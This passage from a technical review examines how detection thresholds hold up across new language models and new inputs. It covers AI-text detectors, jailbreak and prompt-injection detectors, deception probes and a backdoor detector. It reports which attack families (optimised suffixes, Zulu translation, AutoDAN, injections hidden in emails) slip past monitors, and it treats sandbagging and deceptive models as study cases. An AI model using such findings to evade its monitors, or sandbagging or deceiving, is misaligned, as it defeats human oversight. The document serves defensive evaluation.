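| News | 0.99, 41% | 0.97, 1% | 0.85, 9% | 0.95, 11% |
| Creative | 0.99, 99% | 0.98, 40% | 0.91, 27% | 0.97, 30% |

Binoculars had almost the same AUROC on GPT-4.1's academic texts as the running example, but at an FPR of 1% it detected none of them, compared with 37% in the running example. On news, its AUROC was much higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1, but its TPR was lower. A high AUROC can occur with a low TPR if a few percent of human texts score above nearly every AI text, because a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those human texts also misses nearly all the AI texts.

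The zeros for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini come from small samples. David had at most about 400 human texts per domain for them, so an FPR of 1% means at most four false alarms. The result for GPT-4o is more reliable because that dataset was about five times as large. On academic texts from Anthropic models, the TPR fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On creative writing, it fell from 94% to 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rose to 81% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer models are not always harder to detect.

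David also trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each generator. When tested on the generator it was trained on, each classifier caught at least 95% of AI texts in every domain at an FPR of 1%. The newer models' texts therefore still differ from human writing in ways that a detector can learn.

These classifiers transferred unevenly to other generators from the same company. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 detected 22% of o4-mini's texts, while one trained on o4-mini detected 56% of GPT-3.5's. David concludes that detectors transfer better from newer models to older ones than from older to newer.

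The age of the text generators alone doesn't explain which way a detector transfers better. All the large asymmetries among OpenAI models involve o4-mini. The classifier trained on o4-mini caught 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, while the one trained on GPT-4.1 caught 75% of o4-mini's, although OpenAI released both models in April 2025. For the other three OpenAI models, the two directions differ by at most eight percentage points, and sometimes the older model is the better one to train on. Among the Anthropic models, the classifier trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

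David's final experiment shows that the TPR can vary widely even when the FPR is well controlled. David trained larger classifiers on several generators at once and set their thresholds only on human text, from pools of millions of documents. The FPR met its target of 0.1% in every run. But when David trained the detector for both companies' models three times with different random seeds, it detected 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts, even though GPT-4o was in the training data. The FPR on the held-out human texts is not a fully independent check, because David's procedure allowed the threshold to be adjusted using those texts.

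### One threshold frozen across datasets

David trained on the newer generators, but *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) trained its detectors only on HC3 Plus, a collection of human and GPT-3.5 answers. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on validation data (the Youden threshold) and kept it for every later test.

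The paper's best detector combines DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, with 30 measures of style such as readability and vocabulary. At a threshold of 0.60, its balanced accuracy was 99.6% on new questions and answers from HC3 Plus but 86.0% on M4, a benchmark with eight other sets of AI texts, and human texts from five sources. The average on M4 over five training runs was lower, at about 83%.

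When both the generators and the human writing changed, the best detector's TPR fell from 99.9% to 90.6% and its FPR rose from 0.6% to 18.6%. On two other datasets, its FPR was 24% and 44%. These false positive rates make the detector unusable at this threshold on much of the human writing, regardless of its TPR.

The table compares the best detector with one that adds the same measures of style to an older language model, BERT.

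| Texts in M4 | Flagged by BERT version | Flagged by best DeBERTa version |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 98% | 100% |
| Cohere | 90% | 93% |
| Davinci | 85% | 89% |
| FlanT5 | 80% | 94% |
| Dolly | 65% | 73% |
| Dolly 2 | 49% | 76% |
| BLOOMZ | 30% | 95% |
| Llama | 13% | 96% |

How hard a generator's text is to detect depends on the detector. One detector misses nearly all the BLOOMZ and Llama texts, while the other catches them easily. Some of these differences also come from subject matter, since all the Llama texts are peer reviews and all the Dolly 2 texts are WikiHow articles. Subject matter affects false alarms too. A plain BERT detector flagged 42% of human arXiv texts and 10% of human Wikipedia texts, while a plain RoBERTa detector flagged none of the arXiv texts and 52% of the Wikipedia texts.

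The researchers also had two newer generators answer questions from HC3 Plus, which comes closer to changing only the generator. The frozen threshold worked well on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best detector, trained only on text from GPT-3.5, caught 99.6% of 23,463 answers, with an FPR of 0.6% on human answers of this kind. On 1,000 answers by the later Gemini 3.0 Pro, the TPR fell to 82.7%. The researchers describe this as a harder setting, so the generator may not be the only difference.

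### Scores that depend on a surrogate model

Zero-shot detectors do not train on any generator's texts, but their scores still depend on the generator. They would ideally use the probabilities that the generator gave to its own words. Since these are usually unavailable, the detectors compute probabilities with a surrogate, another language model that stands in for the generator. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, scores a text x as

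score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where p(x) is the probability of the text's words according to the surrogate, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability for words that the surrogate would choose itself in the same places. The score is high if the text looks like something the surrogate would write.

Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, measured how much the surrogate matters. With nine open models as both generators and surrogates, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.94 when the surrogate was the generator and 0.71 when it was a different model. They then tried ten surrogates on texts from nine families of generators:

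| Generator family | Worst surrogate's AUROC | Best surrogate's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Doubao | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| GPT | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Llama | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Gemini | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Grok | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Moonshot | 0.58 | 0.98 |

With the worst surrogate for DeepSeek, human texts usually score higher than AI texts, so a threshold set on human writing would still have the intended FPR but would probably catch almost no AI texts. The results with the best surrogate are optimistic, because finding that surrogate requires labelled texts from the generator. Each surrogate also needs its own threshold, because different surrogates give the same human texts different scores.

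Surrogate mismatch may explain why detection changes irregularly as companies update their models. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of models from seven families. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku to 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 0.80 to 0.74 between the first and latest versions of GPT-4o. It rose from 0.80 to 0.83 over three versions of Qwen. The AUROC of RADAR, a trained classifier, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 between the two Haiku models.

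Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which surrogate best fits each text. Using its choices raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on EvoBench from 0.81 to 0.91. The program had trained on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so these families were not new to it. Sun and colleagues report no thresholds. The program would choose different surrogates for different human texts too, so a developer would have to set the threshold on human scores computed with the surrogates it chose.

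### Whether a threshold holds for later generators

The studies disagree mostly because they tested different detectors. Binoculars caught none of GPT-4.1's academic texts in David's thesis, while Pangram missed only 1.3% of GPT-4.1's passages in Jabarian and Imas's comparison. David did not test commercial detectors, and Jabarian and Imas did not test Binoculars. Binoculars with its usual surrogates seems to be a poor choice for recent models, but these results do not show that recent models are undetectable.

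Text length probably also accounts for some of the gap. David cut texts to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, whereas half of Jabarian and Imas's passages were excerpts from novels of about 1,000 words each. *How Short Is Too Short?* derives that the text length a detector needs scales with the inverse square of the per-token difference between human and AI scores. If a new generator halves that difference, texts must be four times as long to keep the same error rates, and changing the threshold cannot compensate.

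Commercial detectors have also done well on later generators. In 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages and on texts by Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Pangram flagged none of the human passages. The Decoder, describing what appears to be the same test, reports that no detector missed more than 0.7% of plain AI text and that Originality.ai flagged 3.8% of the human passages.

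In the 2025 comparison, Originality.ai had missed 37% of Opus 4's passages at a threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 0.1%. A lower threshold would produce fewer misses and more false alarms, but so could a retrained detector or different passages. These results suggest that companies can keep up with new generators, but they do not show that an old threshold kept working, because a company can change both its detector and its threshold between tests.

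The companies' own tests come sooner after each release. Pangram tested its detector on several versions of GPT-5 and on open models that OpenAI had released only days before, and advertises accuracy above 99.8% on GPT-5. GPTZero reports catching 97% of texts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an FPR of 1%, and "initially" 95% for GPT-5. These results are evidence that commercial detectors can work on a new generator from the start, but the companies have an interest in reporting good results.

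Academic tests of unchanged detectors are less encouraging. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) froze detectors trained on each company's earliest model and set thresholds on separate abstracts for FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. It concluded that model turnover undermines screening. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested many kinds of detector on text from five unseen open models and found none that was robust to new generators and new subject matter at once.

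A threshold set on human text can therefore keep its FPR for later generators, as long as the detector is used on the same kind of human writing. These studies give no similar reason to expect the TPR to hold. The detector with a threshold of 0.60 worked almost perfectly on one unseen Gemini model but missed 17% of answers by a later one. Anyone relying on a detector should measure its TPR again after each major model release. This is easier than for a lie detector, because anyone with access to the new model can use it to generate texts that are certain to be positives.

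## When the model stays the same and the inputs change

A threshold can stop working on the model it was set for when people start sending that model different prompts, so a failure on a new model family is not always caused by the change of model. Studies that kept the model fixed and changed the inputs have found some very large failures, both in the threshold and in the ranking.

### From curated prompts to real users

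Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that look inside the subject model:

- MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts
- GradSafe, which does a similar comparison with gradients (how small changes to the model's weights would alter its output)
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations
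- a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

They tested each detector against twelve attack families on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which uses only the text.

MTK stores a bank of 1,600 example prompts, called anchors, half of them malicious. At each layer it sorts the anchors by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest benign ones:

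r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j

where m_j is the number of malicious anchors closer than the j-th nearest benign anchor. For example, if k is 3 and benign and malicious anchors alternate, starting with a benign one, the three benign anchors have ranks 1, 3 and 5, and r is 3. With no malicious anchors among them, r would be 2. The values of r across the layers form the prompt's trajectory. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) then fits an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that scores how unusual a case is, to the trajectories of benign prompts. A prompt therefore gets a high score for an unusual trajectory, which need not be one with many malicious anchors nearby.

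Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
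| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of these are higher. The small calibration set doesn't explain the excess, because when the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the FPR budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

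MTK scored Dolly prompts lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. Part of the reason may be that MTK and the linear probe both use other Dolly prompts as benign examples, so new Dolly prompts get especially low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity uses no such examples and had the same problem.

This is mainly a threshold failure. MTK still ranked attacks well above benign prompts, with an average AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 across models, and setting its threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, switching from the Dolly threshold to the ToxicChat one also lowered the linear probe's average TPR from 95% to 71%. The higher TPR had depended on a threshold that produced four times as many false alarms as intended.

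### A high AUROC with almost no detections

After this recalibration, MTK caught some attack families and missed others almost completely. The table shows the AUROC and TPR for three of the twelve families. SAA adds a template and an optimised string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically.

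| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.94, 11% | 0.92, 0.2% | 0.98, 100% | 0.85, 3% |
| Zulu | 0.90, 3% | 0.98, 75% | 0.96, 69% | 0.87, 11% |
| AutoDAN | 0.97, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.93, 11% | 0.96, 74% |

The most extreme result is SAA on Llama-3, with an AUROC of 0.918 and one detection in 500. The running example has almost the same AUROC and would catch 56% of positives at Llama-3's realised FPR of 3.2%.

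The difference comes from how tightly the attack scores are bunched. Suppose all 500 SAA prompts had the same score. An AUROC of 0.918 would then mean that this score was higher than 91.8% of benign scores and lower than the other 8.2%. Any threshold with an FPR below 8.2% would miss every SAA prompt, and any threshold with a higher FPR would catch them all. In the running example, the positives' scores are spread out, so some exceed even a strict threshold.

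The SAA scores on Llama-2 were nearly identical, so the TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With an AUROC of 0.942, exactly identical scores would have put the jump at an FPR of 5.8%.

Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts from different requests to test whether the scores bunched because all the SAA prompts in the original data contain the same harmful request. MTK caught 0.7% of the new prompts on Llama-3, compared with 97% without the suffix.

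They call these cases operating-point failures, as opposed to ranking failures such as HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3. The distinction is useful but makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. A developer who can tolerate an FPR of 8% could catch all the SAA prompts on Llama-2 by lowering the threshold. But a developer who has to stay below 5% could catch at most about a tenth of them, because too many benign prompts score higher than the rest. In effect, the ranking has failed among the top few percent of benign scores.

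More of these gaps appear when the FPR budget is stricter. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, the highest average TPR that any of the four internal detectors reached on any model was 42%.

### New reference examples and a second signal

MTK's scores depend on its anchors, so Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors with prompts built like SAA attacks, refitting the detector and resetting the threshold each time. As a control, they replaced the same anchors with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, then the average TPR on the other eleven families, both at a 5% budget.

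| Replacement anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4%, 61% | 0.2%, 79% | 44%, 47% | 1%, 56% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0%, 56% | 0.2%, 79% | 36%, 42% | 1%, 56% |
| SAA-like prompts | 71%, 56% | 100%, 73% | 32%, 10% | 100%, 49% |

The new anchors raised detection on Llama-3 and Vicuna from almost zero to 100%, but made results somewhat worse for the other families. They made every result worse on Mistral.

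MTK's formula suggests why. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious anchors ahead of their benign neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did. SAA-like anchors presumably lie close to new SAA prompts, which raises m_j and makes the trajectory look unusual. On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more malicious anchors nearby than benign prompts.

The repair only helps against an attack the developer already knows about. Published results can also depend heavily on the choice of examples. On Mistral, the TPR on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across random sets of anchors, even with the test prompts fixed. Of about 50 random seeds the researchers tried, those in MTK's public release gave the best or second-best average AUROC, so results at those seeds probably overstate its performance somewhat.

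Windowed perplexity caught SAA without any of this. The SAA suffix is very hard for a language model to predict, so at a 1% budget perplexity flagged every SAA prompt on three of the models, though only 25% of them on Vicuna. It did badly against attacks written in fluent language, and its average TPR over the twelve families was only 12% to 25% even at a 5% budget. Perplexity is still a good candidate for the "any fires" rule because it catches a family that the internal detectors mostly miss.

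### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system will read. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested four detectors of it when the instructions moved from standalone prompts into emails and tables. Three are small classifiers (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2), and the fourth is a Qwen model that judges whether a text contains an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 399 benign standalone prompts, then kept it fixed.

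The table shows results for 778 benign documents and 150 documents containing instructions that hijack the task, for example by telling the model to reply in emoji. The last column gives the misses after Biswas reset the threshold for a 1% FPR on these benign documents.

| Detector | FPR on documents | AUROC | Attacks missed | Missed after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 0.42 | 69% | 99% |
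| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 0.63 | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 0.59 | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen judge | 0.1% | 0.91 | 81% | not reported |

For ProtectAI-v2, both the ranking and the threshold failed. Benign documents scored so high that a 1% FPR needed a threshold at the top of the scale, and that threshold missed nearly every attack. Resetting the threshold therefore fixed the false alarms but increased the number of missed attacks. The two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 also failed mainly at ranking.

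The Qwen judge's ranking held up much better, and its FPR was a tenth of the budget, so its threshold was too high for documents. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which probably overstates how much a new threshold would recover. If the judge's scores for attacks and benign inputs followed two equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean catching about a third of the attacks at a 1% FPR, up from a fifth. SAA shows that the true figure could be much lower. Even before the shift, the detectors missed between 31% and 84% of attacks in standalone prompts.

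The documents changed both the benign cases and the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) changed only the benign inputs. Shire and Kim trained a detector that had an F1 of 0.988 on familiar data, then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections about topics such as security and system prompts. It flagged 31% of them. The lowest FPR on these prompts at any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more averaged 23%. Many of the false alarms scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks, so this is a ranking failure for that kind of prompt. Shire and Kim selected the prompts by topic to be difficult, and ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false alarms.

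### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Those studies moved a detector from one kind of input to a few others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this systematically with linear probes that recognise malicious prompts from a model's activations. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets and held out each dataset in turn.

The probes for Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled AUROC of 0.996 with an ordinary random split and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The AUROC dropped by 8 points for Gemma-3-27B and by 15 to 17 points for two small Qwen models.

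At the usual threshold of 0.5, the FPR for Llama ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron emails. The TPR varied even more. The probes caught 91% of the requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, although both datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content.

Fomin also found the threshold with the highest F1 for each dataset that contains both classes. The best thresholds ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. For all the datasets pooled, the best threshold was 0.01.

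That range is weaker evidence for per-dataset thresholds than it appears, for two reasons. About 95% of the BIPIA prompts are attacks, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98 there, which may be the only reason the best threshold is 0.01. F1 can also be nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, which makes the best one close to arbitrary. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 with almost no difference in F1.

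The F1 lost by using 0.5 is more informative than the best threshold itself. For jayavibhav the loss was under 1 point, so its best threshold of 0.73 hardly improves on 0.5. For deepset, where only 37% of prompts are attacks, the loss was 8 points, so there at least 0.5 was the wrong threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, uses a better comparison because its result does not depend on the share of attacks in each data source. It finds a separate threshold for each source, so that all sources have the same FPR, and checks how far these thresholds spread around the single one in use.

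Both the ranking and the threshold failed in Fomin's test, but more on some datasets than others. The AUROC was 0.994 within the safeguard dataset and 0.655 within BIPIA, where no threshold would work well. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 reflects both problems. A different probe scored each dataset, and an offset between the probes' scores lowers the pooled AUROC even if every dataset is well ranked, as it does when model families are pooled.

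A likely cause of the gap is that probes learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe that can distinguish an Enron email from a password-guessing game can infer the label from the dataset alone. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap, since removing the ones the analysis identified changed the AUROC very little.

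### Replies that are supposed to copy

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tests a detector for malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. The detector measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the emails the agent has read, on the theory that a reply carrying a planted instruction will repeat it. The test used a chain of three email agents, and an instruction counted as spreading if both later agents carried out a small calculation it asked for.

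With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 attacks spread. At its default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 11 of the 19 and flagged 36% of benign replies. Nearly all the false alarms were replies to users who had asked the agent to quote an email or reuse it as a template.

None of the 192 benign calibration replies caused a false alarm at the stricter threshold described earlier. Once the templates and source formats changed, the same threshold gave false alarms on 7.8% of Luna's benign replies and 35.9% of those from a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It also caught only one of the 19 attacks. The calibration replies came from only 24 templates. If each template counts as one case, the FPR could still be as high as 14%, compared with less than 2% if all 192 replies count separately.

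The threshold's false positive rate did not carry over to new templates. The detector also ranked replies poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64 for Luna's spreading replies against benign ones, and 0.41 in an earlier run with different benign tasks. A detector that measures copying cannot do much better when half of the benign tasks ask for copying. That share was chosen deliberately, so the false positive rates do not predict those for ordinary email.

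### Lie detectors and a different kind of lie

For lie detectors, a new dataset often contains a new kind of lie. One small test used three datasets from Apollo Research, in which a model plays a deceptive character, hides insider trading, or deliberately answers questions badly (sandbagging). For each of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a researcher trained a linear probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two.

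On new examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, although 19 of the results were at or above 0.5. The lowest AUROCs came from probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, which scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on all five models. These probes usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the sandbagged ones.

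This is a ranking failure. Reversing the scores would raise those AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

The test has serious limits. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the responses, so the small models were processing another model's lies, and nothing would lead them to represent those lies as their own. The role-playing examples are free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so a probe could learn many differences besides honesty. Even for the 1-billion-parameter model, the AUROC within the sandbagging data was at least 0.99, which suggests that a superficial feature distinguishes the sandbagged answers.

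*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports better transfer to three new test sets, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tasks and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those test sets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the transferred probes used the wrong direction. Sandbagging was the hardest target there too. These results suggest that a probe trained on one kind of lie can fail badly on another, but not that it always will.

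### Separating the inputs from the model

Scoring the old and new models on the same prompts, as in the held-out test described earlier, keeps these failures from being mistaken for an effect of the new model family. The choice of prompts still matters because changing the inputs can affect one model much more than another.

In MTK, Tehabsim and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model, aiming for a 5% FPR on Dolly. Someone who compared Llama-3 on Dolly with Mistral on ToxicChat would see the FPR rise from about 5% to 27% and might attribute the whole increase to the change of model. Llama-3's own FPR on ToxicChat was 12%, so the new prompts alone account for about 7 of the 22 percentage points. The other 15 or so appear only when the prompts and the model both change. A test that used Dolly for both models would have missed them, because both FPRs would have stayed close to 5%.

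Fomin's probes caught 99% of the attacks on AI agents in one dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, but none with the smallest Qwen model. In the email test, Sol had far more false alarms than Luna on the same requests, probably because Sol followed instructions better. Sol reproduced the template in full in 46 of 48 replies, while Luna did so in 8.

A researcher needs results for all four combinations of old and new model with old and new inputs. The new inputs should resemble real traffic, including in length, because Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes performed poorly on very long prompts.

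Even when the prompts are identical, a detector that reads a model's answers gets different inputs from each model, because each model writes its own answers. Running the same recorded answers through both models removes this difference, as the small deception test did. This shows how the detector handles each model's activations, but not how it would handle the new model's own answers, so it makes sense to test with both the recorded answers and the answers each model writes.

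## Setting a new threshold for a new model

When an old threshold gives the wrong FPR on a new model, the developer has to set a new one, and the options depend on what data they have from that model. They may have none on the day of release. Benign cases usually come soon afterwards, and labelled positives come last, if at all.

| Data from the new model | Option | Assumption | How to check it |
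|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep the old threshold value | Benign scores fall in the same range as before | Try the value on known families that played no part in setting it |
| None | Use the highest threshold among known families | The new family is like a random draw from the same population | See whether thresholds drift with release date or model size |
| Benign cases | Recompute the percentile | The cases are benign and resemble future traffic | Measure the FPR on a later batch |
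| Benign cases | Rescale scores by their benign mean and spread, then keep the old threshold | Benign scores have the same shape as before | Compare several percentiles of the rescaled scores with the old ones |
| A few labelled pairs | Reset the threshold | Positives still score above benign cases | Compute the AUROC on the labelled cases |
| A few labelled pairs | Refit the score | The labelled positives resemble those to come | Test on a kind of positive left out of the refit |

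### With no data from the new model

Keeping the old value makes sense mainly for scores with a natural zero, such as HalluProbe's. For other scores, the highest threshold among the known families is more likely to keep the FPR within budget. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, study prediction in a new "environment", such as a new electrode in brain recordings. Applied to detectors, their method has four steps:

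1. Split the known families at random into two groups.
2. Train the detector on one group.
3. For each of the m families in the other group, find the threshold that meets the false-positive budget on its benign cases.
4. Sort these m thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one at rank (1 − δ)(m + 1), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable risk that the new family exceeds the budget.

The guarantee requires the families to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new family with any known one would not change their joint distribution. With m known families, the new family's threshold is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the order, so the highest known threshold is too low with a probability of at most 1/(m + 1). This bound is 20% with four known families, 10% with nine and 5% with 19, not counting families used to train the detector. Exchangeability is doubtful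 if newer models are larger or trained in new ways.

Using the highest threshold from the known families can miss many positives in a new one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that benign means range from 0 to 1 across the known families, and that positives in every family average 2 points higher than benign cases. If we set a threshold for a 1% FPR on each family, the highest is 3.33. On a new family with a benign mean of 0, that threshold gives an FPR of 0.04% and a TPR of 9%, whereas a threshold set for a 1% FPR on that family would give a TPR of 37%. Duchi and colleagues found their own methods too cautious and used a little data from the new environment to make them less so. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also combines a small local sample with data from other groups.

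### With benign cases only

The simplest fix is to recompute the percentile, which brought the jailbreak detectors of Tehabsim and colleagues back near their budget. But as calculated earlier, a strict budget requires hundreds or thousands of benign cases.

Rescaling needs fewer cases because every score contributes to the mean and standard deviation. In the running example, 50 benign cases are too few to find the 99th percentile directly, but they are enough to estimate the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean with a standard error of about 0.27 standard deviations. The resulting FPR is typically between 0.5% and 2%.

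Rescaling works only if the shape of the distribution stays the same. Suppose that 3% of the new model's benign cases, perhaps harmless security questions, score around 4 instead of 0. They raise the mean to 0.12 and the standard deviation to 1.21, so the rescaled threshold is 2.94 and the FPR is 2.7%. Fifty cases would include only one or two of these high scores, so the check in the table could easily miss them. Rescaling is best treated as a stopgap until there are enough cases to estimate a percentile.

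### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a version of the percentile rule with a guarantee that holds for any number of calibration cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the general theory, which makes no assumptions about the model that produces the scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to detectors. For n benign calibration cases and a new case x with score s(x), they compute

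p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p(x) is at most the false-positive budget α. The number p(x) is not the probability that x is benign. It describes how x ranks among the benign calibration cases.

The guarantee is that a new benign case raises an alarm with probability at most α. It requires exchangeability, this time between cases, which means that swapping the new benign case with any calibration case must leave their joint distribution unchanged. With 199 calibration cases and no tied scores, the new score is then equally likely to have any of the 200 possible ranks. If the budget is 5%, an alarm requires p(x) ≤ 0.05. At most nine calibration scores can then be higher, so the new score must be among the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only increase p(x), so they never add alarms.

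*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false positives, as any percentile rule does, does not limit the share of misses. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains that the false-positive guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer who must keep false positives within budget still needs the umbrella algorithm's margin.

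If the calibration set is too small for the budget, the detector never raises an alarm. With n = 50, the smallest possible p(x) is 1/51, or about 2%, so no input can meet a 1% budget.

Bista and colleagues calibrated the method on 2,000 legitimate emails with an FPR limit of 1%, then tested it on about 8,000 other emails, roughly half of them phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each email, using only 11 distinct scores. Compared with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data, the conformal threshold lowered the FPR from 4.0% to 0.8% and the TPR from 94% to 88%.

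The ordinary threshold produced too many excess false alarms for sampling error to explain, because the validation set contained about 1,700 legitimate emails. The chosen percentile probably fell on a score that many of these emails shared, and the detector flagged every email with that score. If so, much of the improvement came from handling ties correctly. An ordinary percentile rule can also do this by flagging only emails that score above the tied value.

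Coarse scores also leave part of the allowed FPR unused. GPT-4o gave ten distinct scores, and the conformal threshold caught only 56% of bad emails at an FPR of 0.1%. Averaging three randomised runs per email gave finer scores, which raised the share caught to 73% at an FPR of 0.5%.

### How many clean cases a backdoor detector needed

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, varied the size of the calibration set. The models they studied write out their reasoning about an image before answering a question. In the backdoored versions, a mark in the image steers the reasoning towards an answer chosen by the attacker. The detector gives a high score if the model's preferred answer changes sharply over a passage that depends on the image and has predictable words.

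The threshold for each model and dataset is normally the 95th percentile of scores on 50 clean reasoning traces from that model. The researchers repeated the calibration with 20, 30, 50 and 100 clean traces and tested each threshold on the same 100 items. The average true positive rate stayed high at all four sample sizes and did not rise steadily with more traces.

A few dozen clean cases can be enough to keep the TPR high if the classes are far apart. The detector's average AUROC was 0.99 on datasets like those used to plant the backdoors and 0.98 on others, so small changes to the threshold had little effect on the TPR.

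Zhang and colleagues report only the TPR for the different calibration sizes, so their experiment is less informative about false alarms. The 95th percentile of 20 scores is at or just above the second highest, depending on the formula. A threshold at the second-highest score has an expected FPR of 2/21, or 9.5%, whereas conformal calibration would use the highest score, with an expected FPR of 4.8%. The TPR may have stayed high with the smallest sets partly because their thresholds allowed more false alarms.

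The rule carried over between models. When the threshold was reset for each model using 50 clean traces, the detector caught between 91% and 100% of hijacked answers on four other models, including one from a different family, InternVL3.5.

### When the calibration cases come from elsewhere

If future benign cases tend to score higher than the calibration cases, they are more likely to land in the top ranks, and the conformal guarantee lapses. Bista and colleagues give a limit on the damage:

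FPR ≤ α + ε

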